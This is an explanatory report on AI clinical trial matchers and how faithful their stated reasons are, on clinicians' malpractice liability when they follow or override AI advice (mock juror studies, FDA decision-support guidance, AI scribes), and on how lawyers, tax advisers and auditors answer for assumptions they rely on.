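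Two patients with the same gap could therefore receive different answers from the same matcher. VERDICT avoids this if the values are correct, because its solver applies fixed rules. But it would apply a bad policy just as consistently, and its developers call the choice of policy a value judgement. Wrongly marking a patient eligible wastes staff time and may expose the patient to an unsuitable trial, though site staff usually have a chance to catch the error. Wrongly marking a patient ineligible may deny them their last treatment option, and nobody reviews patients the system never put forward.

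A strict policy also most disadvantages people with sparse records, who may have changed doctors often, lack insurance or speak a different language from their doctors. The developers recommend leaving missing items unresolved when overlooking a patient would be the worse error. They could not measure how the policy affects different groups because the synthetic records contained no reliable information about those groups.

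### Does the stated reason control the decision?

If a matcher rejects the 54-year-old because the record has no kidney result, adding a result of 75 should make the patient eligible. The flip-rate test checks this for rejected patients. The researchers extract the matcher's stated reasons for rejection, and a language model edits the record so that those reasons no longer hold. Another language model discards edits that fail to remove those reasons, create a new one or make no clinical sense. The researchers then run the original matcher on the edited records, and the flip rate is the share of decisions that change to "eligible".

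Of the matchers without a solver, ZSPM changed its decision least often, in 26.6% of cases, and a matcher that went through the criteria one by one changed its decision most often, in 65.0%. Explicitly asking LLMMATCH to list every change that would make the patient eligible raised its rate only from 48.9% to 57.7%. A low rate does not prove that the stated reasons were false, since the decision may also have rested on a reason the matcher did not list. Either way, the patient might take the missing test and be turned away again.

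Within VERDICT's own logic, changing the pivotal conditions always reverses the decision. When the researchers ran the whole system on edited records, the decision reversed 84.3% of the time, because the language model had to read each edited record and could make new mistakes.

A clinician checked 118 of the edits and found roughly 80% valid, but only 7 of the 15 made for VERDICT were valid. After correction for invalid edits, VERDICT's estimated rate is 80.9% (95% confidence interval 56% to 95%), and the best competitor's is 72.7% (65% to 82%). VERDICT is clearly ahead of ZSPM, whose rate is 24.1%, but its lead over the best competitor is uncertain. The test covered only rejected patients, so it does not show whether changing a fact about an accepted patient would make the full system reject them.

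*LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) found a similar weakness with simpler data. The researchers asked seven language models to predict, for example, whether somebody had heart disease, and then to name a change that would reverse the prediction. The models usually succeeded when they could make any change, but the changes were often far larger than necessary. In a task about income, the share of changes that worked fell from 97% to 36% on average when the researchers asked for the smallest one. A clinician who asked which blood pressure would have put a patient at low risk could therefore receive a figure at which the model would still predict high risk. The models in both studies date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

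### Why a better explanation may not mean a better decision

In the VERDICT evaluation, a clinician also compared the system's explanations with those of two competitors, in 16 pairs each, without knowing which system had produced them. The clinician preferred VERDICT's explanation to ZSPM's in 13 pairs and called the other three ties. Against LLMMATCH, the clinician preferred VERDICT's explanation in 11 pairs and LLMMATCH's in three, and called two ties. VERDICT's largest advantage over ZSPM was in actionability, meaning how well an explanation identified unresolved facts and changes that would reverse the decision. The clinician gave VERDICT an average of 5.00 out of 5 for this, and ZSPM 3.12.

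These results come from a small sample, and the clinician reviewers were coauthors of the paper. The sample was designed so that VERDICT's decision differed from the reference label in half of the 32 pairs. The clinician preferred VERDICT's explanation in 13 of those 16 pairs, compared with 11 of the 16 in which its decision matched the label. The researchers take this as evidence that the explanations are useful in themselves, not preferred merely because the decisions are right. But it also means a clinician cannot infer from a good explanation that the decision is correct.

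The developers warn that a reviewer may trust the solver's trace because it is formal, and then check the facts taken from the record less carefully than they would check an ordinary paragraph. They recommend displaying those facts at least as prominently as the solver's output. This is sensible, but they did not test whether it helps reviewers catch errors.

### Real hospital notes

Real records are longer than the synthetic ones, and they often repeat or contradict themselves. In *Translating evidence into practice*, Syed, Hamidi and colleagues (2026) tested an adapted version of TrialGPT, another language-model matcher, on the notes of 149 patients in San Antonio for a single trial. The system found nine of the 11 eligible patients and wrongly accepted three others. Two of the three had Lewy body disease, which the system mistook for the Alzheimer's-related psychosis the trial was studying.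 The third should have been excluded because their heart disease had recently worsened.

These three errors concerned the meaning of facts about the patients, and VERDICT might well have labelled such facts as observed. Missing information caused most of the trouble in the TREC test, but reviewers should probably not assume the same of real notes. However, the study is too small to estimate how common each kind of problem is, and the adapted TrialGPT used a fairly small language model and no solver.

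Even a correct eligibility decision may not settle what a clinician should recommend. A patient may qualify for a trial that is purely diagnostic or conflicts with their treatment plan. *Towards AI-Assisted Clinical Trial Matching* (Fang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes TrialGPT 2.0, which is designed to rank trials by whether they are worth pursuing and to list missing information separately. A cancer centre in Chicago used it alongside its usual review for 27 patients between February and July 2026. The system contributed 69% of the trials that the centre's specialists finally recommended. Fang and colleagues leave responsibility for recommendation, referral, screening and enrolment with clinicians, though a court hearing a malpractice claim need not accept that division.

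## Who answers when a clinician acts on an AI recommendation?

A clinician who follows or rejects an AI recommendation normally answers for the decision as her own. If the patient is harmed and sues, the main question is whether a competent clinician could have made the same choice in the same circumstances, including the AI's advice. No court appears to have decided after a trial whether a clinician was negligent to rely on AI. In experiments, people acting as jurors have judged clinicians most harshly for overriding an AI that turned out to be right.

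### What a patient has to prove

A malpractice claim is a negligence claim against a professional, so the patient must prove a duty of care, a breach and an injury that the breach caused. The parties rarely dispute the duty, because treating a patient creates one. Many claims fail because the patient cannot prove causation. If a radiologist dismisses an AI alert about a tumour, the patient still has to show that earlier treatment would have improved the outcome.

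Countries differ in who judges the standard of care. In the United States, each side hires medical experts, and a jury usually decides which of them to believe. German courts routinely appoint an independent expert, whose opinion often decides the question, as Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*. In England, a judge decides, and a doctor is generally not negligent if a responsible body of doctors would have done the same and their view stands up to logical scrutiny.

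American courts traditionally judged doctors by the customary practice of their profession, though courts in some states now ask what a reasonable physician would have done. The difference could matter while AI tools are new, because a doctor who relies on a tool that few colleagues use cannot appeal to custom but may still be able to show that using it was reasonable.

### Followed or rejected, right or wrong

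Price, Gerke and Cohen (2019), in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence*, worked out how existing US law would probably apply to physicians who receive AI advice. In their example, a hospital's AI tool recommends either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or a much higher one for a woman with ovarian cancer. The recommendation may be right or wrong for her, and her physician may follow or reject it.

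| What the physician does | If the AI recommended standard care | If the AI recommended non-standard care |
|---|---|---|
| Follows correct advice | No injury, so no claim | No injury, so no claim |
| Follows wrong advice | Injury, but probably no liability | Injury and probable liability |
| Rejects correct advice | Injury and probable liability | Injury, but probably no liability |
| Rejects wrong advice | No injury, so no claim | No injury, so no claim |

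On this analysis, the physician's liability depends on whether she gave standard care, not on whether the AI was right. A physician who rejects correct advice to give five times the usual dose would probably not be liable, even though the higher dose would have saved the patient. Ridley's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues* quotes Price and colleagues' conclusion that the "safest" way to use medical AI is to confirm a decision the physician would have made anyway. They saw that this limits the tool's value, since a tool used only to confirm standard care cannot improve on it.

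They predicted, according to the trade publication HealthExec, that courts would accept reliance on AI as a defence for departing from standard care well before holding physicians liable for rejecting AI advice. Later writers have focused on when rejecting or not using AI might become negligent. *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* (2026) describes an emerging argument that once a tool is accurate and widely used, a physician who could have avoided an error by using it may be liable for not doing so. *Augmentation or erosion?*, an October 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, considers that point still some way off because hospitals have adopted AI too unevenly for its use to be customary yet.

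Etkin and Joralemon (2026), in *Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice*, argue that clinicians may also have to ask patients whether they have taken prescribing advice from a chatbot. They cite a study in which ChatGPT found no interaction between Paxlovid, a Covid treatment, and verapamil, a heart drug, but Paxlovid contains ritonavir, which slows the breakdown of verapamil and can raise it to a dangerous level. A doctor who prescribed one of these drugs without asking about the other would already risk a claim. Their proposal would add a question about where the patient got her information.

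The analysis by Price and colleagues is harder to apply when the recommendation is a conditional output. Suppose a patient's record contains no kidney test, and a program recommends the usual dose of a drug on the assumption that her kidneys are healthy. They are failing, and the dose harms her. The table gives no clear answer until somebody decides whether the standard of care depends on what her record showed or on her actual condition. A court would probably ask whether a competent colleague would have ordered the test first. If a competent colleague would have, the physician cannot defend herself by pointing out that she followed both the AI and the guideline.

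### The first lawsuits

Courts have had little chance to test any of this. Two US lawsuits concern TruDi, a navigation system that shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's nose and sinuses. Its maker, Acclarent, announced in 2021 that it had added AI to recognise anatomy and suggest a path for the instrument. The patients had surgery in 2022 and 2023, and each suffered a carotid artery injury and then a stroke. One alleges that the system misled her surgeon about where his instruments were. Acclarent's owner says there is no evidence linking the AI to the injuries.

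In September 2026 a Texas appeals court rejected Acclarent's petition over the disclosure of blacked-out parts of documents, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *عندما يصل الذكاء الاصطناعي الطبي إلى المحكمة*. The court did not address whether the system caused an injury or whether anyone was at fault. The ruling may still matter to surgeons in similar cases, because a company's internal documents could show whether it knew of errors that a surgeon could not have noticed.

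England is at an even earlier stage. *Augmentation or erosion?* cites a September 2026 opinion article reporting that NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the National Health Service in England, has received its first claims in which AI may have played a part. The article also reports that the General Medical Council, which regulates UK doctors, has received referrals about doctors' misuse of AI. These claims and referrals are only allegations, and most malpractice claims end in settlements that create no precedent, so it may be years before a court gives clinicians clear guidance.

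### What mock jurors think of a rejected dose

With no verdicts to study, researchers have asked members of the public to imagine they are on a jury. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) reports an experiment based on the ovarian cancer example, conducted with US adults in March 2020. Each participant read one of four versions. The AI recommended either the standard dose of 900 mg every three weeks or a non-standard dose of 4,500 mg, and the physician either accepted the advice or gave the other dose. The patient was harmed in every version. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made that decision.

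Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with US adults, German adults and German physicians. They included the physicians because German courts rely on medical experts where American courts rely on jurors. The table gives the average ratings. A higher rating means less risk of liability.

| Physician's decision | Dose given | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German physicians |
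|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts standard advice | 900 mg | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Rejects non-standard advice | 900 mg | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Accepts non-standard advice | 4,500 mg | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | about 6.1 |
| Rejects standard advice | 4,500 mg | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

US adults took account of both the AI's advice and the standard dose. In 2020, the rating rose by 1.2 points when the AI agreed with the physician's dose, whichever dose that was, and by about 0.7 points when the physician gave the standard dose. US adults rated physicians who accepted non-standard advice slightly higher than those who rejected it. This contradicts one of Price and colleagues' expectations, that rejecting such advice would be safer for the physician.

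Tacconelli and colleagues present their results as a successful replication, and the four US ratings fall in the same order. But the effect of the AI's agreement shrank from 1.2 points to 0.4. Americans may have become less impressed by AI between 2020 and 2023, or the two samples may have differed in other ways. Both teams excluded many participants, mostly for failing comprehension or attention checks. Tobia and colleagues kept 1,356 of 2,060 and found that including everyone did not change their conclusions. Tacconelli and colleagues kept 1,202 of 2,291 US adults.

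The German physicians may have weighed both factors, as the researchers conclude and as the Americans did. But their ratings fit a simpler explanation about as well, which is that they favoured whoever followed the AI. They rated acceptance of the AI's advice almost equally for either dose, and the statistical test for a combined effect was not significant in an analysis of only 248 physicians. If court-appointed experts also favour doctors who follow the AI, a German doctor who overrides one could be no safer than an American doctor who does.

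Participants in these experiments did not hear an expert explain what a fivefold dose of a chemotherapy drug does to a patient, and that testimony is the part of a trial most likely to change a juror's mind. They also rated the physician's decision rather than reaching a verdict. All but one of the average ratings were above the midpoint of the scale, so participants tended to think the decision acceptable.

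### Radiologists who missed what the AI found

Participants in a second group of studies gave something closer to a verdict. In an experiment published in *NEJM AI* in June 2025, more than 1,300 members of the public read about two radiologists. One had missed a brain bleed in a stroke patient, and the other had missed a chest abnormality, delaying treatment and leading to the patient's death. Some participants read nothing about AI, and others read that an AI had or had not found what the radiologist had missed.

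Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports that just over 56% of participants sided with the patient when the radiologist missed a brain bleed without using AI. The share was 50% when the AI had also missed the bleed and nearly 75% when the AI had found it. The radiologist made the same mistake each time, so the AI's alert alone increased support for the patient by almost 20 percentage points, while its agreement with the radiologist reduced support by only about six.

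Jurors can reasonably give an alert some weight, because a careful radiologist would look again at the place it marks. How much weight it deserves depends on how often the tool is wrong. If 90 of a tool's 100 alerts are false, a radiologist who dismisses one after a second look is probably right. She would be much less likely to be right if only 10 were false. Jurors who don't know the figure may assume the tool is nearly perfect. The lead author, Michael Bernstein, thinks this explains the results.

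The researchers also told some participants the AI's error rates. When the AI had missed the bleed, support for the patient fell from a half to about a third among participants who learned how often scans it had cleared turned out to be abnormal. Error rates could therefore become important evidence for the defence. A hospital that has measured them on its own patients can give its radiologists better evidence than a figure from the vendor's brochure.

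The same group then tested whether the radiologist's procedure matters. In a study published in *Nature Health* in March 2026, 282 participants read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) explains that the patient received a clot-dissolving drug, which made the bleeding worse and caused irreversible injury. In one version the radiologist read the scan once, after the AI had flagged it, and in the other she read it both before and after seeing the AI's result.

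Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that nearly 75% of participants thought a radiologist who read the scan once had failed in her duty of care, compared with 53%, still a majority, for one who read it twice. The first of the two readings was fully independent, since the radiologist reached her own view before she knew what the AI had found. The experiment measured how the procedure looks to jurors, not whether it catches more bleeds.

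### What the experiments imply for clinicians

The experiments suggest that a clinician who overrides an AI faces the most legal risk when the AI recommended standard care or flagged a specific danger. She can reduce the risk by forming her own view first, looking again after an alert, and recording why she disagreed. A clinician who accepts the advice gets some protection from the AI's agreement, but not much if she missed something she should have seen. In the brain bleed case, half of the participants sided with the patient even though the AI had also missed the bleed.

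All of these participants read about patients who had been harmed. If a radiologist correctly overrides 90 false alerts and wrongly overrides one real one, a jury may hear only about the mistake, and not about the 90 unnecessary follow-ups she prevented. Grayson Baird, a coauthor of both radiology studies, warns in Penn State's account that this gives radiologists a reason not to disagree with AI, which leads to anxiety and extra scans for patients.

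Some radiologists already feel this pressure. In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* (2026), a survey of radiologists who read scans remotely, 21 of 65 respondents worried about their legal position when they overrode the AI, and 20 agreed that frequent false alerts made them second-guess their own decisions. The sample is small, and these answers don't show that anyone changed a diagnosis. But a clinician who accepts an AI's advice for fear of being sued is no longer checking it independently.

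### The FDA's test for independent review

A clinician needs to know what a recommendation is based on to disagree with it for good reasons. US law gives some developers an incentive to show her. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some software as a medical device, but since 2016, section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has exempted decision-support software that meets four criteria. The software must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart tracings. It must work with medical information such as diagnoses, test results and guidelines. It must support a health professional's decision about prevention, diagnosis or treatment. Finally, its developer must intend the professional to be able to "independently review the basis" of each recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on it.

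An AI that checks scans for brain bleeds is therefore a device, no matter how clear its explanations are, because it analyses images. The independent-review criterion matters for tools that use the written record, such as a program that suggests a dose based on a patient's diagnosis, weight and laboratory results.

The current guidance, FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), recommends what information the software or its labelling should give the clinician. It dates from 29 January 2026 and replaced a version issued three weeks earlier. The table applies the main recommendations to a dosing program.

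| What the FDA recommends showing | What a dosing program might show |
|---|---|
| The intended use, users and patients | For hospital doctors treating adults; not for emergencies |
| The inputs the software needs, how to obtain them, why they matter and how good they must be | Weight in kilograms, measured within the past week, because the dose is proportional to it |
| How the software reaches its recommendations, in plain language | The dosing rule and the guideline it comes from |
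| The data behind the method and the results of studies that tested it | Few of the patients studied had kidney disease |
| What is known and unknown about this patient, including missing, corrupted or unexpected values | No kidney test on record |

The table comes close to listing what a clinician would need to inspect the assumptions. The last row is the most useful because it concerns the individual patient, while the first four describe the software in general. The FDA also warns against overloading clinicians with information and advises developers to put the details that matter most to the decision first.

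The recommendations would not catch every false input. In the invented case where a nurse recorded 85 kg instead of 58, the program would have had no missing or corrupted value to report, and 85 kg is an ordinary adult weight.

### What changed in January 2026

The FDA's 2022 guidance treated software that gave a single specific recommendation as a device. Under the new guidance, the FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software otherwise meets the criteria. For example, a program may recommend a particular antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and past treatment. A single recommendation is convenient for clinicians, who often find a list of ten options unhelpful. But it gives them no alternatives to compare, so they have to rely more on the accompanying explanation to judge it.

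The FDA used to hold that software for time-critical decisions failed the criterion about supporting a professional's judgement. It now considers such software under the independent-review criterion, reasoning that a clinician in a hurry is unlikely to have time to review anything. Automation bias also tends to increase under time pressure. A program that predicts heart trouble over the long term may fall outside device regulation, while one that predicts it for the next 24 hours does not. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) concludes that the overall approach to urgent decisions has not changed, and that developers still don't know exactly which decisions count as time-critical.

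In *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) report that the FDA issued the 6 January version without asking for public comment, which they consider unusual for changes of this size. The FDA's commissioner said the aim was to cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation.

The statute and guidance address only whether the FDA regulates the software as a device, not who pays when a patient is harmed. The guidance is not binding, so developers may meet the statute in other ways. The exemption depends on what the developer intended the clinician to be able to do, so a program can qualify even if a particular clinician never opens the explanation. In a malpractice suit, that clinician could not defend herself by saying that the software was exempt or, if it was a device, that the FDA had cleared it.

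What the program displayed might matter a great deal in such a suit, though. If it showed "no kidney test on record" and the clinician prescribed anyway, the patient's lawyer would ask the clinician why. If the program had silently assumed a normal result, the clinician would have a better defence, and the patient might sue the developer instead.

### Signing a note that AI drafted

Many clinicians now use AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft a note for the clinician to read, correct and sign. Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, treats AI scribes much like human ones and expects the clinician to authenticate the entry by signing it. A Texas law that took effect in September 2025 requires practitioners who use AI for diagnosis to review the records the AI creates and tell patients that they use it. NHS England, in its 2025 guidance on AI scribes, also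 expects staff to check the output before they act on it.

An AI scribe can make two kinds of mistake that are hard for a clinician to notice. It can leave something out, and nothing on the page will show that it's missing. It can also add a plausible sentence. Suppose a doctor never asks a patient about kidney disease, but the scribe writes "no history of kidney disease" because most such notes include the phrase. The sentence looks routine, and a doctor with 20 notes to sign at the end of the day may well miss the error.

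Once she signs the note, a colleague will assume that she asked the question. A trial-matching system such as VERDICT would probably label the statement as observed, so it would no longer list a gap it might otherwise have flagged for follow-up. The doctor answers for the statement because she adopted it. In a later lawsuit, the note may be the main evidence of what happened in the room, and a recording that showed she had never asked would hurt her defence.

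Comparing the draft with the recording would catch the invented sentence, but not a patient's own mistake about her kidneys. AI scribes have not changed the doctor's responsibility for that kind of mistake. A doctor may usually rely on what patients say, unless something else in the record or the examination should have made the doctor doubt it.

### What regulators and professional bodies expect

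Medical regulators have mostly applied their existing rules to AI. The General Medical Council holds UK doctors responsible for the decisions they take when using AI and requires them to keep clear and accurate records. In the United States, the Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the boards that license doctors, adopted a policy on AI in 2024. The Federation expects physicians who follow AI advice to be ready to show that the treatment met the standard of care, and those who depart from a significant recommendation to record their reasons.

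The opinion article cited in *Augmentation or erosion?* gives similar advice and adds that clinicians should be able to justify accepting or rejecting a recommendation on grounds other than that the system produced it. The note "AI flagged a possible bleed; the same bright area appears on the 2023 scan and is calcification" would meet that standard, unlike "AI result reviewed", because it states the fact on which the decision depends and lets a colleague check it. If the 2023 scan turns out to belong to another patient, the note also shows exactly where the reasoning failed.

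Such a note takes perhaps a minute to write, so a radiologist could not reasonably write one for every scan on which she and the AI agree. It makes most sense when they disagree or when the recommendation rests on a missing or doubtful fact. These are also the decisions a court is most likely to examine.

Professional bodies are also trying to change who is liable. The American Medical Association's policy is that liability should fall on whoever is best placed to know an AI system's risks and reduce them, which will often be the developer or the hospital. Bettelheim (November 2026) reported in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* that doctors were seeking legal protection from AI errors.

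A liability shield for every doctor who followed an AI would strengthen the incentive to follow it that mock jurors' judgments already create, and would most harm patients whose records are wrong. A shield for doctors who checked the doubtful facts and recorded their reasons, whether or not they followed the AI, would leave them free to disagree with it.

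## How do other professional advisers answer for assumptions and for work they did not do?

Professional advisers often sign conclusions that depend on facts they have not checked or on work that somebody else did. Lawyers, tax advisers, auditors, actuaries and expert witnesses may generally do this if it is reasonable, and they then answer for the decision to rely. An actuary or expert witness who tells the reader that an assumption is untested can often leave responsibility for it with somebody else. A lawyer sometimes can, but an auditor cannot. Most of these rules are about relying on a person or a firm, so they fit AI models imperfectly.

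### A hypothetical patent valuation

In an invented example, a company buys a patent by issuing new shares to its inventor. An AI model predicts that the patent will earn $2 million a year in royalties for ten years. With a discount rate of 10%, which converts future income into today's money, that forecast values the patent at $12.3 million. A proof checker confirms the calculation, but nobody tests the royalty forecast. The patent then earns only $0.8 million a year, and a correct forecast would have valued it at $4.9 million.

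Five advisers use the forecast. The company's lawyer gives an opinion that the new shares are fully paid, and the board's resolution requires a patent worth at least $10 million in exchange for them. A tax adviser uses the patent's value to calculate the company's deductions. An auditor examines that value in the company's accounts. An actuary prices insurance on a $10 million loan secured by the patent. An expert witness uses the forecast to calculate damages in a lawsuit.

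The key condition for the lawyer is a royalty below about $1.63 million a year, because the patent would then be worth less than $10 million.

### What a lawyer may assume in an opinion letter

A patent opinion usually advises the company that paid for it. Lawyers also write opinion letters for third parties, such as a bank that wants to know whether a loan agreement will bind the borrower. Checking every fact would cost more than the bank would gain, so the lawyer customarily assumes that signatures are genuine and that copies match the originals.

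In *Fortress v. Dechert* (2011), a New York appeals court dismissed lenders' claims against a law firm that had given an opinion on a loan with forged documents. The court dismissed them because the firm had stated in the opinion that it assumed the signatures were genuine and had not investigated the facts.

A lawyer may not rely on an assumption she knows to be false or on information she knows to be unreliable. Suppose a lawyer giving a bank an opinion on a company's loan has watched an officer forge a signature. The statement "if the signatures are genuine, the loan binds the company" would still be true, but it would mislead the bank, which would reasonably infer that she had no reason to doubt the signatures.

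A firm may also have to take account of what its other lawyers know. In *Dean Foods v. Pappathanasi* (2004), a Massachusetts court held a law firm liable to the buyer of its client's business because the firm's opinion letter had failed to disclose a grand jury investigation that some of its lawyers had worked on.

Lawyers may assume less when a company offers shares to the public. In the United States, the company must file a lawyer's opinion that the shares are legally issued, fully paid and non-assessable, meaning that shareholders will owe nothing further. The SEC's *Legality and Tax Opinions in Registered Offerings* (2011), which is not binding, describes what staff at the US securities regulator will accept. The staff object to assumptions that are overly broad, that "assume away" the relevant issue, or that concern material or easily checked facts. For example, a lawyer should not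 assume that the company legally exists or has enough authorised shares, because she can look up both. She may assume that officers' factual statements are correct and that investors will pay what they have promised.

A lawyer may also assume a legal point in her opinion if another lawyer gives an opinion on it. For example, if the main lawyer lacks expertise in the law of a company's home jurisdiction, a local lawyer can give an opinion that the company exists and has properly authorised a bond. The main lawyer may then assume those points in her own opinion that the bond is binding. The company files both opinions, and both lawyers must consent to being named, so investors know who reached the conclusions about local law that the main lawyer assumed.

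The staff sometimes accept an assumption for a limited time. A company may register securities before its board has settled the terms, and sell them later. The lawyer's first opinion may assume that the board will take the necessary steps. Once the company sells the securities, it must file an updated opinion without those assumptions. This approach would be sensible for many conditional AI outputs, because it sets a point by which somebody must replace the assumption with a fact.

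The lawyer in the hypothetical could not write "assuming the patent is worth at least $10 million". Shares are fully paid only if the company receives what the board's resolution requires, so she would be assuming what she has to determine. She could ask the company's officers to certify the value. But if she knew that they had copied the figure from an untested model, their certificate would let her blame them without giving her better evidence of the value.

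If the company is incorporated in Delaware, her task is easier, because the directors' judgement of the patent's value is conclusive unless there is actual fraud. She would then need to confirm that they had made such a judgement, which they might not have done if they simply accepted the model's figure.

### Reasonable assumptions in tax advice

The US Treasury's Circular 230 regulates lawyers, accountants and others who practise before the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). Under section 10.37, which FindLaw reproduces as of January 2025, an adviser giving written advice must use reasonable factual and legal assumptions, make reasonable efforts to establish the relevant facts, and consider the facts she knows or should know. She may not take into account the chance that the IRS will never audit the return, so if she doubts a valuation, she cannot justify using it by saying that nobody was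 likely to check.

She also may not rely on anyone's statement, forecast or appraisal if she should know that it, or an assumption behind it, is incorrect, incomplete or inconsistent. She may rely on another person's advice only if the advice was reasonable and she relies on it in good faith. Her reliance is unreasonable if she should know that the other person is not competent or has a prohibited conflict of interest.

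These tests are stricter than a rule against using facts that the adviser knows to be false. Rule 11 lets a lawyer plead a fact that she expects to prove later, if she labels it as such, but a tax adviser's assumption must be reasonable when she gives the advice.

The IRS judges a tax adviser against a reasonable practitioner, taking into account what the client asked her to do. If she knows that others will use her opinion to market a tax shelter, the IRS gives particular weight to the added risk of not knowing each taxpayer's circumstances. An AI developer is in a similar position, because it designs a tool for users whose cases it will never see.

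Until 2014, Circular 230 had more detailed rules for certain tax opinions. According to the New York State Bar Association, advisers had to put all factual assumptions in a separate section of the advice, and such formal requirements were among the most burdensome. The Journal of Accountancy reported that practitioners widely considered the rules unworkable. Many added a standard disclaimer to almost every email so that the rules would not apply, but the disclaimer gave clients no useful information about any particular assumption.

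The replacement rule, section 10.37, requires assumptions to be reasonable but does not expressly require the adviser to list them. This was probably an improvement for most advice, but a client can now receive advice that complies with the rule without learning which assumption the result depends on.

Tax opinions filed for public offerings must disclose their assumptions, but the SEC staff will not accept an opinion that begins "Assuming the registrant is a partnership" if the tax treatment depends on whether the company is one. The adviser has to answer that question herself. If she cannot reach a conclusion on an important point, she must say so, explain why and discuss the alternatives. If the law is uncertain, she may write that the company "should" receive a certain treatment, or that it is "more likely than not" to receive it, and explain why she cannot write "will", whereas a proof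 certificate has no comparable scale of confidence.

The tax adviser in the hypothetical cannot easily treat the AI model as another adviser, because section 10.37 refers to the advice of another "person". She would be safer treating the royalty forecast as her own assumption, which must be reasonable. If the company's budget shows royalties of only $0.9 million next year, she should notice the inconsistency and resolve it before she uses the forecast. Even if nothing contradicts the forecast, she should make some effort to test it, perhaps by asking what similar patents have earned.

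Another part of Circular 230, section 10.22, presumes that an adviser who relies on someone else's work was diligent if she used reasonable care in engaging, supervising, training and evaluating that person (Code of Federal Regulations, 2010). She would struggle to claim this presumption for an AI model, even one she evaluated carefully, because it is not a person and she probably had no part in training it.

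If the deductions turn out to be too large, the company owes the unpaid tax. The IRS may discipline the adviser if she relied on the forecast unreasonably, and the company may sue her for negligence. Circular 230 does not replace the other legal and ethical standards that apply to her.

### Why auditors cannot pass on an assumption

An auditor gives an opinion on whether a company's accounts fairly present its finances. Many of the figures are estimates, such as the value of a patent. For US-listed companies, *AS 2501*, a standard of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), requires the auditor to identify the significant assumptions behind an estimate and evaluate whether they are reasonable. An assumption is normally significant if a small change would greatly affect the estimate, if it is open to manipulation or bias, or if it depends on data that nobody can observe. A forecast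 of the patent's royalties qualifies on at least the last two grounds.

The auditor must also evaluate the assumptions together. Suppose the patent will earn $1.8 million a year instead of $2 million, for nine years instead of ten, and the right discount rate is 11% instead of 10%. Any one of these changes alone would leave the patent worth more than $11 million, but all three would reduce its value to $9.97 million.

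Under AS 2501, an auditor can test an estimate by examining how the company produced it, making her own estimate, or looking at what happened afterwards. For instance, if the patent earned only $200,000 in the three months after the date of the accounts, the forecast of $2 million a year would look doubtful. These results might be more informative than a long review of the model, provided the shortfall reflected conditions that already existed at that date.

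Auditors must identify a company's significant assumptions before they can evaluate them. CPA Practice Advisor's *PCAOB’s Latest ‘Audit Focus’ Explores Challenges of Auditing Accounting Estimates* (2025) reports that PCAOB inspectors still find auditors who have not done this.

Auditors often hire specialists, such as patent valuers, for questions outside accounting. Under PCAOB's *AS 1210*, the auditor must assess the specialist's credentials, experience, reputation and objectivity. The two also agree who will test the data, assumptions and methods, and the auditor documents the agreement. How closely the auditor then reviews the work depends on its importance to the audit, the risk of a serious error and the specialist's skill. If the specialist lacks a reasonable basis for a significant assumption, the auditor ordinarily has to do more work or ask the specialist to do it.

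An auditor doesn't have to repeat everything a company's specialist did, according to CFO Dive's report on PCAOB guidance. But she has to do more than collect the specialist's report. RSM's summary of the PCAOB's findings describes auditors who put the report in the audit file and did nothing else to evaluate it. It also describes auditors who ignored the company data behind a specialist's estimate, such as the employee records behind an actuary's calculation. If those records left out 300 employees, the pension figure would be wrong even if the actuary made no mistakes.

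Under the international standard ISA 620, the auditor is solely responsible for the audit opinion, even when using an expert's work. AUASB's *Auditing Standard ASA 620 Using the Work of an Auditor's Expert* (2021) applies the same rule in Australia, as does FRC's *ISA (UK) 620* (2019) in the United Kingdom. AUASB's *The Auditor’s Responsibility for the Conclusion* extends the rule to experts hired by the company's management.

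The auditor may still accept an expert's conclusions as evidence after properly evaluating the work. The rule concerns who answers for the audit opinion. The auditor does not have to know how to value patents, but she must do some of the checking herself, as must a lawyer who signs a court paper.

Under ISA 620, an auditor who gives a clean opinion normally may not mention an expert whose work she used, so she cannot write that the accounts are fair "assuming the valuer was right". This is stricter than the rule for opinion letters, but it suits the purpose of an audit, because investors already have the company's own figures and rely on the auditor to have examined the assumptions behind them.

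An AI model is not a specialist under AS 1210, which refers to a "person (or firm)", or ISA 620, which refers to an individual or organisation. But a PCAOB rule published on GovInfo requires auditors to evaluate the data, significant assumptions and methods (which may include models) that a company's specialist uses. If the company's valuer used an AI model, the auditor would therefore examine it as part of the valuer's method.

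If the company used the model without a valuer, a closer comparison is AS 2501's rules on pricing services, which sell estimates of what bonds and other financial instruments are worth. The auditor considers the service's experience with the type of instrument, its method, and whether the company could influence its figures. When there are no recent trades to compare with the estimate, she must also evaluate the method and the inputs. Patents rarely have a market price, so by analogy she should examine the royalty forecast closely.

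### Actuaries and the rule on silence

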